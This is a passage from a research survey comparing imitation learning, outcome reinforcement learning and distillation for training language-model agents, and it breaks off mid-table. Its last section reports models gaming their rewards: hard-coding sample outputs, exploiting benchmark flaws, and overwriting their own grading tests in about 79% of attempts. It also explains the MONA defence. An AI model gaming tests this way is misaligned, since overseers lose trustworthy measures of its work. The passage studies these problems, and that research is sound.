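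With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then fell, probably because larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. With too little training data, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues also found that long fine-tuning raised accuracy on a single guess but sharply lowered the chance that 100 guesses included a correct one, so they stopped after two passes. Fine-tuning without RL can therefore also reduce coverage.

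When a reliable checker is available at the time of use, a few samples from the base model can match RL on problems the base model already solves fairly often. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, one GRPO answer was about as likely to be right as the best of two to four base samples on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. With eight or more attempts on MATH-500, the base model did better than the GRPO model.

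For a single problem, the number of base attempts needed to match an RL-trained model that succeeds with probability $q$ is

$$n=\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

A base model needs 5 attempts to match $q=0.8$ if $p=0.3$, 32 if $p=0.05$ and about 1,600 if $p=0.001$. Ten attempts can be too few on real software tasks, even with a perfect selector. In the experiments of Golubev and colleagues, the untrained model solved fewer SWE-bench Verified issues under those conditions than the final agent did in one attempt.

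Whether RL or repeated sampling is the better choice also depends on how many questions the model will answer. The 20-pass training run of Yuan and colleagues drew about 1.15 million rollouts. Best-of-4 takes three extra attempts per question, so it would match that total after about 380,000 questions. Stopping training after five passes, which kept most of the gain in pass@1, would lower that number to about 96,000. These figures leave out the compute for the updates, an omission that favours RL, and the work of checking answers. RL takes much less compute per answer for a model that answers millions of questions. For a few thousand hard questions with a dependable checker, sampling takes less compute and keeps the rare solutions that RL tends to lose.

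## Experiments that vary the length of the task

In most comparisons, longer tasks also differ in other ways. AppWorld's harder test, for example, has both longer tasks and unfamiliar apps. A few studies vary the length but keep the kind of task the same. Length here means the number of dependent steps, not the amount of text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates the two because an agent whose software keeps summarising its progress can get through a long task with little text in view.

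Imitation and outcome RL can both get worse as tasks get longer. Outcome RL's advantage over imitation grows only where imitation gets worse faster.

### Following a plan for many turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the model could only go wrong in carrying out the steps.

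If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s=0.5$, a per-step reliability of 99% gives about 69 steps and 99.9% gives about 693. A small difference in reliability that is hard to detect on a short test can therefore greatly change the success rate on a long one.

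The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so they did worse than a constant error rate would imply. When they answered directly, without written reasoning, nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers in the transcript so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even though the score counted only whether the model updated the previous total correctly. They call this self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the transcript was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. The compounding-error bounds allow for a copy that does badly after its first mistake, and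 self-conditioning is one way this happens in language models. Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar happened in roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark.

With their reasoning mode switched on, Qwen3 models were no longer affected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Developers train this mode with RL, which might remove the effect by teaching the model to aim for success instead of continuing the text in front of it. But the reasoning mode also drops the reasoning from earlier turns and works out each new turn afresh, and this might explain the result instead. Hiding old turns from a model without the reasoning mode reduced the effect too, which supports the second explanation. Asking a model to write out its steps did not remove the effect. The experiment did not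 compare models that differ only in RL training, so it cannot show how much RL contributed.

### Imitation in a planning game

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) controlled both the length of the tasks and the quality of the training data. The model plays a game in which it starts with a stock of materials, some of them useless, and must combine them in the right order to make a target item. The recipes cover three domains: alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Short tasks need 1 to 5 actions, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 to 13. An attempt ends after 20 steps.

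The researchers trained a randomly initialized model of about 100 million parameters to copy demonstrations. They call this stage pretraining, but it is SFT from scratch, so its results show how imitation depends on the length of the task.

After copying only short demonstrations, the model solved 93.1% of short tasks within eight attempts, 0.8% of middle-length ones and no long ones. It had learned the individual recipes but could not chain them. Adding 5% of the available middle-length demonstrations, about 2% of all the demonstrated steps, raised the success rate on middle-length tasks to 51.9%.

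Long tasks needed somewhat more demonstrations. A model trained to imitate all the short and medium-length demonstrations solved 2.7% of the long tasks. Adding 5% of the long demonstrations, which made up 0.9% of the steps, raised this to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%. Adding all of them gave no further improvement. The number of training updates was the same in each case, so extra training does not explain the gains.

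The model trained with 5% of the long demonstrations succeeded in only 41.6% of single attempts at middle tasks, compared with 87.7% for the model trained without any. A few extra demonstrations are unlikely to have caused such a large drop, so the exact figures may vary a lot between training runs.

Including written recipes and intermediate goals in the demonstrations, rather than the actions alone, also helped more on long tasks (46 points) than on short ones (9 points).

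These results do not contradict the length-free bounds for imitation, which assume the same number of complete demonstrations at every length. In this data, short demonstrations outnumbered long ones by at least 17 to 1. The experiment shows that imitation fails on long tasks when the training data contains few or no long demonstrations, which is usual in practice because they are expensive to collect.

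### Where outcome RL helps and where it stops

Men and colleagues next mixed bad patterns into the demonstrations. In a good pattern, the model reasons its way to the right action, while in a bad one it picks materials without reasoning and often gets nothing. They built three starting models from demonstrations in which none, half or two-thirds of the patterns were bad. They then trained each model on alchemy tasks of one length, using either GRPO with a reward for final success or on-policy distillation from a teacher that solved every task.

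The table gives single-attempt success rates, averaged over the three test lengths and all three domains. Each cell lists GRPO first and distillation second.

| Bad patterns | Before | Trained on short tasks | Trained on middle tasks | Trained on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.4%, 77.6% | 79.0%, 77.9% | 79.2%, 78.2% |
| Half | 26.1% | 36.2%, 42.7% | 39.6%, 41.4% | 38.5%, 41.3% |
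| Two-thirds | 15.2% | 22.6%, 33.6% | 14.9%, 34.1% | 13.6%, 33.8% |

Men and colleagues divide these results into three regions. In the first row, further training is unnecessary because all the patterns the model knows work about equally well. Its remaining errors come mostly from recipes it has not mastered, which it learns better through SFT. When half the patterns are bad, both methods work by making the model use its good patterns more often, and the improvement carries over to the two domains not used in training. When two-thirds are bad, GRPO helps only when it trains on short tasks. On middle and long tasks, the model no longer learns anything from the final reward, while distillation still gains almost 19 points.

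The regions therefore depend on what the model learned first as much as on length. For the model with half bad patterns, the effect of length on the gap is visible in a comparison at each test length. Both RL and distillation trained on middle tasks here:

| Test tasks | Imitation only | GRPO | Distillation | GRPO's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 68.1% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 10.3 |
| Middle | 9.3% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 22.1 |
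| Long | 0.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 8.0 |

GRPO's lead over imitation first grows with task length and then shrinks, because imitation already does fairly well on short tasks and GRPO also fails more than 90% of the time on long ones. An experiment that tested only part of this range could therefore find only the growth or only the decline. This experiment had no comparison run that continued imitation training for as long as GRPO trained, so some of GRPO's gain could come from the extra training.

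A shortage of successes explains at least as much of GRPO's failure on long tasks as credit assignment (working out which actions caused the result), which Men and colleagues consider the main cause. The model with half bad patterns solved 9.4% of long alchemy tasks within eight attempts, so roughly one in eleven groups of eight attempts would give GRPO something to learn from. The model with two-thirds bad patterns solved none, and its GRPO updates stayed at zero early in training, as expected when every attempt fails.

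The evidence for credit assignment comes from comparing the main directions in which the parameters had moved early in training with those at the end. The match got worse for GRPO as the training tasks got longer, but stayed fairly high for distillation. Yet when half the patterns were bad, GRPO ended up slightly better after training on long tasks than on short ones. At 9 to 13 steps, the noisier updates apparently did little harm as long as some attempts succeeded.

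### Credit for fifty actions

The problem is easier to see in a longer task. Suppose an agent fails after 50 steps, two of which were bad. GRPO penalises the 48 good steps too, just as it penalises the correct first steps in the mask problem.

Other attempts offset this only in part. If two of eight succeed, the advantages are again +1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. With two bad actions per failure, the group contains 100 good actions in successes and 288 in failures, and their average advantage is

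$$\frac{100\times1.73-288\times0.58}{388}\approx0.02.$$

The bad actions average −0.58, so the update is right on average. But the net push towards a good action is about a hundredth the size of the individual pushes that make it up, so chance can easily outweigh it. In a five-step task with the same two successes and two bad actions per failure, good actions would average about 0.25.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) traces part of the problem to GRPO's baseline, which is the average result from the start of the task. An agent may raise its chance of success from 25% to 80% by doing its first 40 steps well. If it then fails, the failure is strong evidence about the last ten steps and almost none about the first 40, but GRPO compares the result with 25% for all 50. PPO can use a different baseline at each step, although it has to learn those baselines from the same rare rewards.

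Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, estimate how fast the noise grows. A policy-gradient update multiplies the result $R$ (minus a baseline $b$) by a sum with one term per action:

$$\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on $R$, the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions $H$. A task four times as long then needs about four times as many attempts for an equally precise update.

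The experiment used Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The model filled at most one cell per turn and was rewarded only for completing the puzzle. The alternative to RL was an evolution strategy, which makes small random changes to all the model's parameters, runs each altered model through the whole task and moves towards the changes that scored best. Its update does not sum over actions. With matched computation, the two approaches were competitive at 5 and 10 cells. At 15, GRPO solved 40.6% of the puzzles and the evolution strategy 53.1%, while PPO was ineffective. The evolution strategy's lead at 15 cells fits the theory, but it is a difference of four puzzles, because the test had 32 at each length.

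Results on phone tasks are similar. In *SOLAR-RL* (2026), GRPO with a reward for the whole attempt stopped improving after about 200 training steps on tasks of 14 or more actions, while a version that assigned credit to individual actions kept improving. The turn-level rewards in ProCredit and SWE-MILE address the same weakness. Allowing more turns does not remove the need for better credit assignment. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared limits of 15 and 50 turns for GRPO and found that the higher limit helped on AppWorld but made training unstable on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark.

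### What a teacher adds on long tasks

On-policy distillation avoids much of this problem because the teacher scores every token. In the 50-step failure, a good teacher would give high scores to the 48 good actions and low scores to the two bad ones, so the student would learn something even if no attempt ever succeeded. That is why distillation kept working in the planning game where GRPO had stopped.

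However, the teacher there was close to ideal, since it scored 100% and its training data included the test tasks. Following it also made the student's attempts less varied. When half the patterns were bad, the models trained by distillation solved 46% to 48% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with 53% to 55% for GRPO, although distillation was ahead on single attempts.

A perfect score did not make a teacher useful if it knew different recipes. Men and colleagues trained a second teacher that made the same items by other valid routes. In their illustration, one route to wool uses grass seed and a lamb, and the other uses cotton seed and spinning. The table gives success in single attempts at middle-length tasks for the student with half bad patterns, which trained only on alchemy:

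| Domain | Before | Teacher with the student's recipes | Teacher with other recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 13.0% | 42.2% | 6.1% |
| Farming | 9.7% | 30.9% | 27.0% |
| Electronics | 5.3% | 26.5% | 20.8% |

The second teacher did pass on the habit of reasoning before acting, which is why the student improved in domains it had not trained on. In alchemy, however, training with this teacher damaged the student's existing knowledge of recipes without replacing it. Men and colleagues' explanation is that the habit is the same in every task, so thousands of small updates add up, while each recipe needs its own correction. The teacher also treats the student's valid recipes as mistakes because they differ from what it would have done. The student's score rose early in training and collapsed later, which fits this account.

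A teacher's feedback can also weaken as a long attempt goes on. *TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far student and teacher disagreed at each turn of ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. Of the turns that could be measured reliably, the last third supplied only 3.6% to 4.5% of the training loss. At later turns, the disagreement was often smaller in failed attempts than in successful ones. Failed attempts tend to fall into loops, and both models can predict the next line of a loop, so the measured disagreement is small when the student most needs correcting.

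Zhou and colleagues' method cuts off attempts at a depth that it adjusts during training, and gradually gives later turns more weight. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 86.3% accuracy with this method, compared with 83.0% with plain distillation, and training took less than half the time. The cut-off alone saved time without improving accuracy, while the weighting alone reached 85.1%. On questions that needed several searches, plain distillation did slightly better after the same number of updates. The study compared only versions of distillation, so it does not show how SFT or GRPO would have done with the same student.

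Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, did compare all three, on BFCL and AppWorld. Their method has the model read its own failed attempt and pick up to three steps that caused the failure, with advice for each. A copy of the model that sees the advice then acts as the teacher for those steps only. The scores below are success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over four attempts:

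| Training | BFCL | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| SFT on a stronger model's attempts | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Self-distillation on whole failed attempts | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Self-distillation on selected steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

In 631 failures on BFCL, the model picked 765 steps, about 1.2 per failure. This resembles the 50-step example, where nearly everything the agent did was fine. Restricting the feedback to the picked steps added 11 points on BFCL, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation of why self-distillation did poorly on code repair.

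The lead over GRPO is less convincing. GRPO gained only 1.5 points on AppWorld in this study, with four attempts per task, compared with almost 50 points for another Qwen model of this size in the ProCredit experiments. SFT recovered 44% of GRPO's gain on BFCL and 56% on AppWorld, but the AppWorld share amounts to less than one point. Yeo and colleagues did not vary task length, so their study is evidence about where feedback should go, but not about how each method scales with task length.

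### Why pass@k misleads on long tasks

When the base model almost never succeeds, its pass@k no longer shows what RL could reach. Suppose a model can take each step in a good or a bad way, takes the good way half the time, and fails if it ever takes the bad one. Training then raises the share of good steps to 90%.

| Steps | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@8 | Base, pass@256 | Trained, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
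| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 22% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.02% | 12% |

Training changed only how often the model uses skills it already had. On the 20-step task, this looks like a new ability because the base model fails even with 256 attempts.

Similarly, in the planning game, GRPO on middle tasks raised the share of long tasks that the model with half bad patterns solved within eight attempts from 6.0% to 21.3%. The starting model with two-thirds bad patterns solved none of 480 long tasks in eight attempts each, and distillation on short tasks raised its success rate to 8.3%. Men and colleagues do not count either gain as a new ability, because they knew the starting models had already copied the good patterns. Another of their experiments, in which they left one style of planning out of the farming demonstrations, supports this reading. Distillation made that style more common in alchemy,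 but it did not appear in farming.

Nobody knows an ordinary language model's training data this well, so the argument is much harder to check for such a model. A low pass@k also matters in practice, whether or not the model has the ability. In the 20-step example, a user of the base model would need about 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance of a success, so repeated sampling could not replace training.

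### How long the long tasks are

The tasks in these experiments are short by current standards. Those counted as long take 9 to 13 actions in the planning game, 15 moves in Sudoku and 14 or more actions on a phone. Sinha and colleagues tested 100 turns and more, but their task was repeated addition. An agent that works on a software project for a day takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and matched comparisons at that length are scarce.

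Liu, Ma and colleagues come closest in *KLong* (2026). They trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take 12 hours. They considered outcome RL on complete attempts infeasible at that length, so they cut attempts off after a time limit, raised the limit in stages and had another model grade the unfinished work.

On PaperBench, a test of 20 such papers, the model averaged 38.6 points after general SFT. Imitating long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised this to 55.9, and RL then raised it to 62.6. The teacher scored 69.8. Imitation accounted for 72% of the total gain. It also taught the model to persist, raising the average number of turns per attempt from 115 to 733. Because RL started from a model that had already imitated a strong teacher, the 72% does not show what either method would have achieved alone. A fair test would run RL with the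 same amount of computation on the model as it was before imitation, but few groups could run it because each attempt takes 12 hours.

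## Evidence from developers' reports on large training runs

Companies that release large models run RL on a scale that few research groups can afford, and some publish scores from before and after each training stage. These reports show how much each stage added in a full-sized system. They are weaker evidence about which training target works best, because each stage has its own data and computing budget and starts from the model the previous stage produced. A late stage may add little because the earlier ones left little to gain. Developers also seldom report failed runs.

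### Games, where the models copied people

In two famous game-playing systems, imitation meant copying people instead of another model.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. They first trained a network to predict experts' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted 57% of the moves in a held-out test. They then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning (RL). The copy played against its own earlier versions, and training made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. The RL network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, while the best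 earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11%.

However, AlphaGo, which searches through possible continuations, played better when the weaker imitation network proposed the moves to consider. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. RL's loss of variety also appears in the pass@k curves of language models.

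AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a player takes thousands of actions in about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent trained only on recordings of human games had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of RL, the final agents, one for each of the game's three races, had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of players.

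The researchers also tested smaller versions on a single map with a limited amount of RL. The ratings below are on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies drawn from human games | 1,540 |

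Without human games, RL did much worse than imitation alone. Building and using aircraft, for example, takes a precise sequence of actions that random exploration will almost never produce, and a half-learned attempt makes the agent play worse. Starting RL from the imitation-trained agent added only 84 points. Most of the later gain came from penalizing the agent for departing from human play during RL. On AppWorld, a similar penalty made almost no difference, but those tasks were much shorter and the base model already succeeded fairly often.

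### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek released in January and *Nature* published in September, describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, which used about 5.3 million rollouts.

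R1-Zero had no SFT stage, but it had learned from worked solutions during pretraining. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated SFT with RL:

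1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. RL on reasoning tasks, including a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.
3. SFT on about 800,000 samples, which combined filtered solutions from the RL model with data on other subjects.
4. RL on both reasoning and general tasks.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 (SFT) | After stage 2 (RL) | After stage 3 (SFT) | After stage 4 (RL) |
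|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

With only thousands of examples, the first SFT stage achieved 70% of R1-Zero's gain on AIME over the base model's 15.6%. The second SFT stage added 19 points on code editing, as much as the RL stage before it. DeepSeek attributes this gain to the added software engineering data and the large body of non-reasoning text. Across all the tests, neither SFT nor RL was clearly the main source of capability.

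The SWE-bench Verified score changed least. DeepSeek had not used much RL on software engineering because each attempt takes so long to evaluate, so the small gain is weak evidence about what RL could do there.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model in two ways, and SFT on solutions written by R1 gave better results than applying large-scale RL directly. This shows the value of a strong teacher, but R1 had acquired much of its own skill through RL. The result is therefore no reason for a developer without a stronger model to copy from to give up RL.

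### A teacher at a tenth of the cost

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation. On AIME 2024, a small model reached 67.6% with RL, which took 17,920 GPU-hours, and 74.4% with distillation, which took 1,800. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also gives these figures, attributes the difference in GPU-hours to the teacher's feedback on every token.

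According to the Qwen team, distillation also raised pass@64, so it did more than make the student more reliable on problems it could already solve. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

For its largest model, with 235 billion parameters, the Qwen3 team began with a short SFT stage on another reasoning model's solutions. RL on 3,995 problems then raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates. This 15-point gain is weak evidence about the limits of imitation, because the team kept the SFT stage small to leave the model room to explore.

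### How far more RL can go

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL gains grow with compute. They fitted this curve to accuracy on held-out mathematics problems:

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $R_C$ is the accuracy after compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B=1$, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching half of it, and reaching 99% takes 99 times as much.

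The researchers combined the best choices they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. R1-Zero's RL run also took about 100,000 GPU-hours, on older chips, and used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

Recipes differed in their performance ceilings and in how quickly they approached them. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and the choice of loss function also affected the ceiling. Other choices mostly affected speed. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation made little difference, although it had hurt LOOP on AppWorld, where attempts could earn partial credit. Training worked best when the model generating the rollouts could lag up to eight updates behind the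 model being trained.

The share of RL's gain that imitation recovers therefore depends on where the RL recipe in the comparison levels off. Most of the matched experiments used far less compute than ScaleRL and stopped too early to show where that would be. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that lead at small compute budgets fall behind at large ones, so a ranking from a short run may not hold at larger scale.

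The ceiling is uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, at a point most runs don't reach. Before that, a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount fits about equally well. Both formulas reliably predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but they predicted coding and planning scores less reliably.

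### Stage scores from 2026

The clearest recent figures come from Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*. Their team at Amazon started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. They ran SFT on 9 million public examples, many of them written by strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2, and then seven RL stages in sequence. The table covers five of those stages:

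| RL stage | Test | Before the stage | After the stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 | 90.8% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Reasoning | GPQA (science) | 68.2% | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| General agent | τ²-Bench, retail | 74.0% | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Coding agent | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
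| Search agent | BrowseComp | 34.2% | 37.2% | 37.1% |

On competition mathematics, the model trained with SFT alone scored higher than the official GLM-4.5-Air release, which scored 84.2% on AIME 2025. RL on reasoning then lowered the SFT model's score by less than one problem out of 30, but raised its science scores. The gains were larger for single programs and customer-service tasks.

RL aimed at software engineering added only 2.2 points to Rufus-Air's score, and the finished model no longer had that gain. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, RL added 18.5 points on the same benchmark to an agent trained only on its own successes. Rufus-Air had already trained on about 549,000 coding-agent examples, so its small gain fits the pattern in competitive programming, where RL also added little after SFT on a strong teacher's solutions. But Rufus-Air had also been through four earlier RL stages,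 which may have supplied some of its skill.

Chang and colleagues conclude that SFT builds broad capabilities and RL refines them. They give no base model scores on these tests, so each method's contribution is unknown. They also say that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations.

In a much smaller system, by contrast, outcome RL supplied most of the gain. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) tests a 9-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot. The untrained model solved none of 100 test cases because its output was always in an invalid format. SFT on 1,475 examples from a teacher raised the score to 14, and outcome RL raised it to 84, so imitation supplied 17% of the total gain. With so few demonstrations, SFT mostly taught the model to give valid commands, and the model had to learn the task through RL.

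*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes the reverse order. For the largest model (375 billion parameters), the developers trained five specialists with RL, merged their parameters and then ran SFT, mainly on attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 37.8% to 70.2% over these stages. RL and SFT fixed different problems. At the start, 12.9% of attempts contained a loop in which the agent kept trying to interrupt or close a program. RL changed the form of these loops but not how often they occurred, and they disappeared during SFT. The RL tasks had not included terminal work of this kind, so this result does not compare the two methods directly.

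The same developers used no RL stage for their 32-billion-parameter model. After SFT, it scored 62.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, within eight points of the model more than ten times its size. Imitation can evidently make a model quite capable at agent tasks, at least when strong teachers are available.

### Copying as a way to combine skills

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with SFT followed by RL using GRPO. DeepSeek then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers to train a single model through on-policy distillation. This step replaced the mixed RL stage used for its previous model.

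Distillation can also restore skills that a later stage has damaged. According to *GLM-5* (2026), RL on one objective after another can gradually erode what a model learned earlier. This may have happened to Rufus-Air's software engineering skills. GLM-5's training therefore ends with on-policy distillation, with the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar step partway through a series of RL stages.

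With these recipes, the last stage before release may be a form of imitation, even though much of the skill it passes on came from outcome RL. Scores from before and after that stage measure how well the developers combined the specialists, not whether imitation could have produced those specialists.

Closed laboratories publish much less about individual stages. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Without scores from just before and after the RL stage, outsiders cannot tell how much the added compute improved capability.

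## Experiments on the cost of safer training targets

Most of the comparisons so far treat a test score as a measure of capability. If a model can raise its score without doing the task, such comparisons flatter outcome RL and make the alternatives look more expensive than they are. The capability cost of a more supervised or myopic target is the performance on the intended task that a developer loses by using it in place of outcome RL:

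$$\text{capability cost}=J_{\text{intended}}(\text{outcome RL})-J_{\text{intended}}(\text{safer target}).$$

$J_{\text{intended}}$ measures how well a model does the job its designers intended, for example on tests it could neither see nor change during training.

Suppose that three models each attempt 100 programming tasks, and some of the tests are weak enough for a wrong program to pass:

| Training | Tasks solved | Tests gamed | Score | Cost judged by score | Capability cost |
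|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome RL | 50 | 30 | 80 | – | – |
| Safer target A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −10 |
| Safer target B | 45 | 0 | 45 | 35 | 5 |

Target A produces the best programming model of the three, and target B's model is only slightly worse than outcome RL's, but a developer who saw only the scores would reject both of these safer targets.

### How much of a coding score comes from gaming

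The invented figure of 30 tasks may be far too high or too low, depending on whether the model can exploit the tests that produce the score. For *X-Coder*, researchers read 700 attempts by their RL-trained model at LiveCodeBench problems and found some gaming in 60 of them (8.6%). Fifty-six of these programs hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and the other four gave a constant or similarly empty guess. But 59 of the 60 failed the hidden tests, and the remaining one also contained a correct general algorithm. Discounting that attempt would lower the model's score by 0.14 points, while RL had added 2.3 to 4.3 points over SFT on two versions of the benchmark, so gaming does not explain RL's lead there.

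Tests for software repairs are easier to satisfy by accident. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a language model try to write wrong patches that still passed the tests. On the 28 tasks where it succeeded, 134 publicly submitted systems scored 28.6 points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of that difference reflects which tasks the attacking model could pass at all, but a real, modest effect remained after the audit allowed for this.

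Even the uncorrected figure would change the earlier comparisons only a little. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks were hackable and gaming explained all 28.6 points, it would add 2.9 points to a score. Subtracting 2.9 points from the score of Golubev and colleagues' RL agent, and nothing from their other models' scores, raises RFT's share of the gain on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 37%. The true correction is probably smaller, because weak tests seem to help nearly every system. Of the 134 submissions, 130 did better on the hackable tasks.

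Outcome RL may still make deliberate exploits more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, its sibling trained with outcome RL, in 13.9%. If every exploit turned a failure into a success, exploits inflated R1-Zero's score by about 13 points more than V3's. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this evidence suggestive because it covers one model family under one protocol.

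A model with access to the checking code can learn to cheat on most attempts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade it. In early runs, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts before RL, and afterwards it passed by cheating in about 79%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also trained models on a reward they could game. When cheating began, true performance stopped improving in two models and fell in two others. A score from such an environment is almost useless as a measure of capability, and no fixed correction would make it reliable.

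### Approval in place of later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a method for preventing multi-step reward hacking when developers cannot detect the cheating and so cannot penalise it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In a multi-step hack, the model needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. For example, it might write an easy test and then a program that does only what the test checks.

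In situation $s_i$, ordinary RL favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a).$$

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards are excluded, so an action earns nothing for its actual later effects. The training program splits each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update.

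Take a model that writes tests and then a program. Suppose the overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, and correct tests earn 0.1. The program then earns the fraction of those tests that it passes:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to test-writing, ordinary RL | Credit to test-writing, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
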